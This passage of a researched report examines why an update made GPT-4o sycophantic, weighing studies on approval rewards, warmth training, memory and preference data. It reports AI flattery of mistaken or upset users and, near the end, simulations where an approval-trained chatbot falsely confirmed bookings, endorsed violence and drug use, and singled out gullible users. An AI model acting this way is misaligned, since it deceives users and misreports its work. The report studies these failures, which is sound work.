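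The researchers then had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased, the selected response was sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement earned a higher average reward, and less often on the others. Both changes were in the direction predicted from the mean gap. In a looser comparison, an existing public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

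The main weakness is that the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth, length or confidence as well as agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to style. None of the three reward models was trained on thumbs ratings. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

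*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from actual training. The Meta researchers wanted to know whether a reward can favour agreement without any human ratings. They had one AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another use them to score responses. Nobody had mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views".

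Researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher in the copies trained to emphasize the values than in those trained to suppress them. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when inappropriate agreement was higher in the "emphasize" copies for all 20 values.

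The gap grew with training, as one would expect if the reward slightly favoured agreement. But the effect was small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had deliberately picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With randomly chosen values, the results went in both directions. For OpenAI's case, the experiment is mainly a reminder that signals other than thumbs ratings can favour agreement, possibly including those a company relies on to prevent it.

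### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The amount should be just large enough to stop training from raising agreement above the base model's rate. They prove that, of all the models that don't exceed that rate, this correction yields the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced.

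In the invented example with λ = 1.5, the penalty would be 0.5, so agreeing would earn 1, the same as correcting, and agreement would fall from 40% to 20%. With λ = 0.5 there would be no penalty, because agreement is already below the base rate, at 8%. A company that had already reduced agreement to 3% would probably want something stricter, since the method only prevents training from making the model worse than it was at the start.

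To apply the penalty, a company needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses agree with them. Both are hard to detect, because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief by omission. Training may also produce forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they leave open how much of the benefit of ordinary training would survive it. They do cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

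### Gaps in the thumbs explanation

OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the April model several times, leaving out a different change each time. If the version without the thumbs reward were much less sycophantic, that would be strong evidence that the reward mattered. OpenAI has not published any such experiment.

OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and it wrote that the April changes had looked beneficial individually. But it had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so the separate tests could have shown other improvements while missing a rise in flattery. They are therefore poor evidence that the changes were individually harmless.

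The closest published experiment is Meta's work with hearts, in which Han and colleagues varied only the weight on user approval. With a weight of 0.1, people left 9.7% more hearts than with a weight of zero, and with 0.3 they left 28% more. The most visible change the researchers saw in the responses was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness scores fell at both weights, and fell further at 0.3. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both. Han and colleagues explain that the more training focuses on hearts, the less room there is to improve anything else.

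Meta also had a problem very similar to the one OpenAI describes. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

These results make OpenAI's account more believable because they show that, in a real product, a reward for approval can change a chatbot's tone and weaken other rewards. None of the three rewards measured agreement with false beliefs, so the results don't show that the chatbot became more sycophantic.

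Outsiders also don't know the weights OpenAI used in training. In the worked example, a thumbs reward of 0.5 leaves the model far less sycophantic than it was at the start, while a reward of 1.5 leaves it far more sycophantic. OpenAI's public statements are compatible with either outcome.

The timing is a more serious problem for the view that the thumbs reward alone was to blame, because the flattery may have started before the update that added it. On 25 April, the day the rollout finished, Sam Altman replied to a user who had complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that Altman agreed and promised to fix it. "Lately" is an odd word for a change that was still reaching users, and two days later Altman criticized the last couple of updates, not just the latest.

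There were warning signs in March too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails are not a measurement of sycophancy, and other features of the chatbot could have contributed to them. But a reward that OpenAI introduced in April cannot have caused emails sent in March. Unless the company was already using thumbs ratings in some other harmful way, they explain at most why the April version was worse than the one before.

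### Memory

Memory might contribute to sycophancy without any change to the reward, by supplying a user's opinions even when the current question is neutral. Shapira and colleagues count earlier turns of a conversation as part of the prompt because a user's position can emerge gradually. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested.

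OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company described the April change as an improvement in how the model used memory, which is too vague to show whether the model was drawing on more personal information than before. Memory may well have contributed to some of the worst conversations, but there is little to suggest that it was the main cause.

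### Training for warmth

Training a model to be friendlier can also make it more sycophantic, even without ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the rewritten responses.

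They gave the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. The average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and was 7.4 overall. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

The gap was larger when the user was wrong or upset. When a question included a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. When the user also expressed emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. Sadness had the strongest effect of any single emotion, widening the gap to 11.9 points even without a mistaken belief. This is unfortunate because people who are sad and mistaken may be the ones who most need a correction.

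Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Lost ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm responses averaged 734 characters against 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the overall gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.
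- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

The cold models are the most convincing of these controls. If any extra training on those conversations made models less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The researchers point out that cold and warm responses may still differ in ways other than warmth. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

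This experiment shows that GPT-4o could become more sycophantic without being rewarded for users' approval. It does not show that OpenAI did anything similar in April. OpenAI said that it had adjusted the default personality to make it "feel more intuitive and effective", which may or may not have involved making it warmer. OpenAI's training is also more elaborate than a single round of teaching a model to imitate examples. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same drawback.

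Thumbs ratings could also lead to sycophancy by making a model warmer. At Meta, training on hearts made the chatbot's tone more positive, and in the Oxford experiment, training for a warmer tone made models agree more often with false beliefs. If users like a friendly manner, their ratings might therefore make a model agree with them more, even if they never reward a false statement. No one has tested both steps in one experiment, and training on hearts may produce a different kind of warmth from training on rewritten answers, as in the Oxford experiment.

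The worked example also shows how training for warmth and rewarding thumbs-ups could combine. Suppose fine-tuning for a friendlier manner doubles the base model's agreement from 20% to 40%, and the company also adds a thumbs-up reward of 0.5. These numbers are again invented, and β is still 2.

| Change | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3% |
| Warmer base model only | 8% |
| Thumbs reward only | 8% |
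| Both | 20% |

Either change alone adds about five percentage points, because the primary reward still offsets most of the damage. Together they add more than 16. A team that tested them separately could reasonably have judged each rise tolerable and expected a total of about 13%. That would fit OpenAI's description of changes that looked fine individually but caused trouble in combination. Other combinations of causes would fit it too, including some in which the thumbs reward had very little effect.

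## Do people's ratings favour flattery, and is that where sycophancy comes from?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people tend to give flattering responses a thumbs-up. The evidence that people rate agreement above correction is fairly good for advice about their own lives and mixed elsewhere. Even if people do favour flattery, ratings need not be the source of a model's sycophancy, because the model may learn to agree with people long before anyone rates its answers. The most detailed study of the origins of sycophancy points mainly to earlier stages of training, but it examined ordinary training methods, not an update like the one OpenAI released in April.

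### The 2023 study behind the claim

Much of the case against human ratings goes back to a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human ratings. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it, and they sometimes dropped a correct answer when the user only asked if they were sure. One of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

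To find out whether ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature had influenced the choice:

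probability that people prefer A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the estimated weight of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

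Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the crowd-workers' choices, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. Endorsing a false belief therefore helps a response because it agrees with the user but hurts it because it is wrong, and the regression alone does not show which effect is larger in a given case.

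In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced responses that endorsed them as convincingly as possible, picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. However, the bare corrections gave no explanation, and a reward model trained for helpfulness may well score them lower for that. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, although for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

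Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Many of their errors were therefore probably failures to spot a persuasive falsehood. Better-informed raters could help with that problem, but not with users who simply like hearing that they are right.

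The effect of training on these preferences was mixed. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased feedback on their work. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the earlier training stages had probably contributed. Many later papers cite their work for the claim that human ratings cause sycophancy without mentioning this.

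### Advice about people's own conflicts

Researchers were slow to ask people what they thought of sycophantic responses. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ways of measuring sycophancy and found none that recorded how people perceived it. They also wrote that only one paper in their sample had used crowd-workers, overlooking the crowd-workers in the 2023 study. But those crowd-workers only chose between two responses and did not report what they thought of either.

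*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 and later in the journal Science, filled much of this gap. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that, on average, the models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often. For general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58%, or a difference in percentage points, which would put them at 87%.

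The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer every time, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Reddit's moral verdicts may be wrong, but the researchers got similar results when they used crowd-workers' judgments as the standard.

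They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the rest to a non-sycophantic one.

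Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with disapproving ones.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
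| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The researchers measured trust with an established questionnaire about an adviser's competence and integrity, and participants rated the sycophantic AI 6 to 9% higher on both. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own views.

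Among these studies, the live chat is the closest to a controlled version of a thumbs rating. Each person saw only one version of the chatbot, had a stake in the answer, and rated it immediately, without knowing how the advice would turn out. People rated agreement higher, though by less than half a point out of seven. A warm tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so in this setting people seem to have been rewarding the agreement itself, not the friendliness that often comes with it.

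The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So we don't know how a flattering reply would compare with a tactful one that sympathized with the user and then raised the other person's point of view. A company that wants to avoid sycophancy would presumably aim for the tactful reply, and users might like it nearly as much. The researchers asked people whether they would come back to the chatbot but did not observe whether they did.

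### Thumbs on real conversations

In a 2026 study of Claude published by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues used more than half a million interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that might lead users to less accurate beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. In one kind of case, a user described an elaborate theory of persecution and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". In another, Claude wrote messages to a user's romantic partner, and the user apparently sent them word for word.

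Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe type, distorted beliefs, occurred about once in 1,300. But among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the average conversation. This was true of all three types and across different subjects, which makes it less likely that the difference arises because people give better ratings when they talk about relationships than when they debug code.

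In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on Claude's advice or judgments. The exception was people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, who still rated the conversations favourably. Someone who regrets sending a message on Claude's advice can give a thumbs-down if they return to the same conversation, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to. Collecting ratings later would therefore catch some bad advice but might miss the most serious delusions.

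These ratings are an imperfect measure of how users respond to sycophancy. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating the user, but many of the other conversations involved ready-made messages or decisions, which can disempower users without flattering them. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. Still, the ratings were higher, when one would expect them to be lower if users noticed and disliked this kind of response.

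Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. Users seemed to like such responses, but the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them.

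The prompts were artificial, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a bias toward flattery in raw clicks does not necessarily carry over to a reward model trained for broader aims. A developer who trains directly on clicks has less protection against that bias.

### What people preferred in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta revisited the 2023 question with more data and a stricter definition. They analysed 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and scored each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 responses, the grader's verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

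The examples came from three sources. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose responses as if they were the user. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type in a prompt and vote for the better of two responses. In Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time.

For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table shows this margin, in percentage points, for all claims and for several kinds of claim.

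| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small partly because the two responses were often equally agreeable. These ties made up 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the earlier invented example, where training nearly doubled the rate of agreement. A slight preference among raters can therefore still matter after heavy optimization, but only if they prefer agreement with false claims as well as true ones.

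Much of the time, people's ratings did not favour flattery. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which a developer would want a reward model to learn. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. They add, however, that a reward model trained on many valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

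Chatbot Arena doesn't fit the reassuring pattern. Its margin for invalid moral claims, 23.4 points, was the largest in the table, and its overall margin rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. This is worrying because its voters resemble ChatGPT's users more closely than the other two groups do. They write their own prompts, receive no detailed instructions and choose whichever response they like. They also seem to favour misplaced agreement most in moral and personal matters, like the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

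The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, because the paper includes any category with more than 100 examples. The two responses in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so people may have preferred the more agreeable model for other reasons. When the researchers checked only whether the preferred response was more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, they found only a slight difference in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and almost none in Community Alignment.

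The "preferences" in these datasets come from crowd-workers playing a role, website visitors judging answers to their own questions, and annotators in a study of values. These groups reward agreement to different degrees, so a company can influence how much its ratings favour agreement by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The origin of sycophancy is easier to study in models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three fairly small models of this kind, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, their developers trained all three on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable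 answers.

The researchers gave every version three existing tests:

- **SycEval** uses questions in mathematics and medicine. After a correct answer, the test insists on a wrong one, sometimes citing an invented study, and records how often the model gives in.
- **The Perez test** introduces a user with stated opinions, then asks for the model's view on a related question. A model that ignored the user's opinions would agree about 50% of the time.
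- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice and records how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

The table shows the scores as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
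| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four and left it unchanged in one. In every case, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Fine-tuning had its clearest effect on personal advice, where it raised the score by 27 to 35 points.

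The base models' scores are harder to interpret. A base model only continues text, so it may side with a user because that is a plausible continuation. Many of the base models' responses to the advice questions were also incoherent. The comparison between fine-tuning and preference training does not have these problems.

Preference training raised OLMo 3's average ELEPHANT score by only 4 points, but some behaviours changed more. On the Reddit quarrels in which the forum had blamed the writer, the share of responses that validated the writer's feelings rose from 74.0% to 87.6%. The share that accepted the writer's framing of events fell from 87.7% to 70.5%, which offset much of the rise. A user would probably still find the model more flattering.

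The largest late increase in sycophancy, 11.7 points on the Perez test, came in OLMo 3's final training stage, where rewards depended on checkable answers and not on anyone's approval. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model agree with users more even when no rater has rewarded agreement.

To see which training data might be responsible, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made their responses clearly more sycophantic, but the effect in OLMo 3 was close to zero. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction.

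The fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as the preference examples did, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times more fine-tuning examples than preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning. Many of the high-scoring datasets featured personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

This part of the argument is weaker than the test scores because counting examples assumes that each one has a similar effect on the model, and the two stages train it in different ways. In all three model families, the preferred responses also activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push the models somewhat towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues say that these measurements do not establish causes.

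They also point out a more basic limitation, that much of the fine-tuning data consisted of answers written by leading commercial models already trained on preferences. If human ratings had made a commercial model flattering, a small open model could have become flattering by imitating it. The open model's own preference training might then appear to play no part, even though the commercial model's preference training was partly responsible. The researchers found that one dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than the models' own training data did, but they describe this check as preliminary. Developers of commercial models could investigate this properly by testing intermediate versions of their own models.

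### Grading instructions and user profiles

Other sources of sycophancy don't involve human ratings. At the end of an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with AI-written grading instructions, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9% with neutral instructions, 39.9% with instructions that emphasized pleasant-sounding values, and 36.9% with instructions that suppressed them. Emphasizing a value therefore added about two percentage points, out of a total gap of 2.95 between emphasizing and suppressing it.

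Some instructions did more harm, and the gap for supportiveness was almost six points. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A company could make the mistake of using such instructions while believing that it had replaced biased human raters with a principled standard.

Personal information about the user had a larger effect, even without training. The researchers gave 14 models a set of messages designed to invite misplaced agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI rolled back.

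A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The effect therefore seems to come from relevant information about the user, not from the amount of text. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, with a total increase of 2.42 points if that conversation was technical and 3.53 if it was with the same user.

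The experiment used invented users with tidy profiles, while a real memory feature stores patchier information. Its results can't be used to estimate how much memory contributed to the sycophancy in April 2025. They do show that two people could see different amounts of sycophancy from the same model because ChatGPT had stored more about one of them.

### What this means for OpenAI's account

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues asked how much of a finished model's sycophancy was already there before preference training. OpenAI was trying to explain why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the version before it, so the paper does not rebut OpenAI's claim that users' ratings were partly to blame.

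Suppose a model scores 75 on a test of sycophancy, and adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raises the score to 85. About 88% of the final score was there before the new reward, so most of the model's sycophancy came from elsewhere, but the reward caused all of the increase that users noticed. Only that increase is relevant to deciding whether to remove the reward.

Another difference is that the open models learned from paired comparisons, whereas OpenAI's new reward came from people rating their own conversations. The live-chat experiment, the ratings of Claude and the votes in Chatbot Arena all suggest that people are most inclined to reward agreement when they rate their own conversations. Results from paired data may therefore understate the risk of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

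Ordinary training recipes also do not show what happens when one signal has too much influence. Preference training added little sycophancy on average in the open models, but their developers were trying to produce balanced assistants. The covariance condition in the previous section implies that the same ratings can be harmless or harmful depending on how they are combined with other rewards. None of these studies varied the weight on a thumbs reward, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's account either.

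These findings refute the broader claim that people generally prefer flattery and that models become sycophantic by learning this from ratings. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to an invalid moral claim. The open models became highly sycophantic on personal advice before any preference training, which sometimes reduced the sycophancy. Profiles and AI-written grading instructions can also increase sycophancy without any human ratings.

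Yang and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility from users to developers, who choose the examples that a model imitates. The same is true of the thumbs reward, since OpenAI decided to use the ratings and how much weight to give them. Removing such a reward would undo only what the reward had added. The model would keep whatever it had learned from its example answers, which fits the complaints about GPT-4o that predate the April update.

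## Can training on approval teach a model to deceive and to single out gullible users?

In November 2024, almost six months before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues published simulations in which they trained a chatbot on user approval. It learned to report bookings that it had not made, endorse political violence and encourage users to take drugs. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies to those users and to behave well with the rest.

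The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they used language models to play all the users. These simulated users may differ a good deal from real people.

### Feedback gaming

Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for the general problem of getting good ratings in ways that do not serve the person giving them. Flattery is one example. Another is falsely reporting that a hotel room is booked, which need not involve any praise or agreement.

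Other researchers had used the term "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving better ratings without making them better off. Williams and colleagues thought the term too strong for their examples because it suggests a deep or lasting change in what users want. In their simulations, users' standards stay the same and the chatbot exploits a weakness in those standards. For example, a traveller who wants a room rates a message falsely confirming one as highly as they would a true one.

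Some of these weaknesses affect everyone. For example, travellers can't see whether a chatbot's booking went through, so it can deceive them without knowing anything about them. Other weaknesses affect only some people. One person tempted to start gambling again may want permission, while another wants to be talked out of it, so a chatbot has to identify who wants permission before it can exploit that wish.

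### The four settings

The researchers built four settings covering 28 kinds of situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings. No training run used the same opening twice, so the chatbot could not do well by memorizing good replies.

In the therapy talk experiment, a user tells a therapy chatbot about one of twelve problems, including anger, drinking, gambling, overspending and theft. The chatbot also receives notes, which stand in for a memory feature, on the user's name, age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. In the basic version, every user wants to give in to temptation and gives high ratings to replies that approve of doing so. The conversation ends after one reply.

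In the booking-help task, a user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The chatbot sends a request to a booking system, which always returns an error that the user cannot see. The language model playing the user has been told that "The user doesn't like errors", so an honest reply tends to get a poor rating. The chatbot's instructions include a reminder that the user will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. They also forbid giving ticket details that did not come from a successful request, so making up a confirmation breaks them.

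In the third setting, advice on actions, the user is still deciding whether to do something risky, such as try online bingo or skip their medication. After the chatbot replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate determines whether they do. The user then tells the chatbot what happened. Users who take the risk always enjoy it, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

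In the political questions, a simulated user with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asks for the chatbot's opinion. The question seems neutral, but its wording reveals the user's ideology, and the user prefers replies that match it.

### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained for safety. At first it behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on actions.

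In each round, the current version of the chatbot held a new batch of conversations, and a language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. This model was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because Llama was not realistic enough. They calculated each rating by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If it gave a 60% chance to an 8 and 40% to a 9, for example, the rating was 8.4. When a conversation had more than one reply, they averaged the ratings.

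The researchers then ranked the conversations. They treated the top sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at playing users who give feedback only occasionally.

The top sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples however poor the replies were. This happened even in the booking setting, where the untrained chatbot's average rating was only 2.91. Real users who disliked every reply might not leave any thumbs-up, so selecting examples by rank may have made it easier for training to get started.

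Finally, the researchers trained the chatbot on the good and bad examples and used the new version for the next batch of conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a developer would probably choose that one. OpenAI similarly chose HH, the version that users liked best in its A/B tests.

Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They suspect that their method was too weak for longer conversations, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

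### How the update works

For the update, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024) and found that it performed as well as or better than methods that use pairs of responses.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that, under this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, such as their current wealth, and not only by its absolute size. KTO similarly treats a change in the model as a gain or a loss.

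The method compares the model being trained with a fixed reference version. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make models more factual, gives the basic quantity:

r = log (probability of the response now ÷ its probability under the reference version)

If training has made a response more likely, r is positive, and if training has made it less likely, r is negative. The value of each example is then

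- σ(β(r − z)) for a response labelled good
- σ(β(z − r)) for a response labelled bad

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference point, z, measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference version. In KTO, β sets how quickly the curve flattens out, whereas in the earlier worked example it was the optimization pressure. Training raises these values by making good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The full method also has weights that balance the two kinds of example.

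Suppose z is 0 and a reply with a thumbs-up is 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes each token about 10% more likely, r is roughly 20 and the value of the example rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second increase of the same size in r adds only 0.10. Examples that the model has already learned therefore have less influence on the next adjustment than the others do.

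In early experiments, the team used a simpler method that trained the model to imitate only the best conversations. The results were similar, but training was slower and less reliable. The harmful behaviour therefore did not depend on the details of KTO, or even on having thumbs-down examples.

### What the chatbot learned

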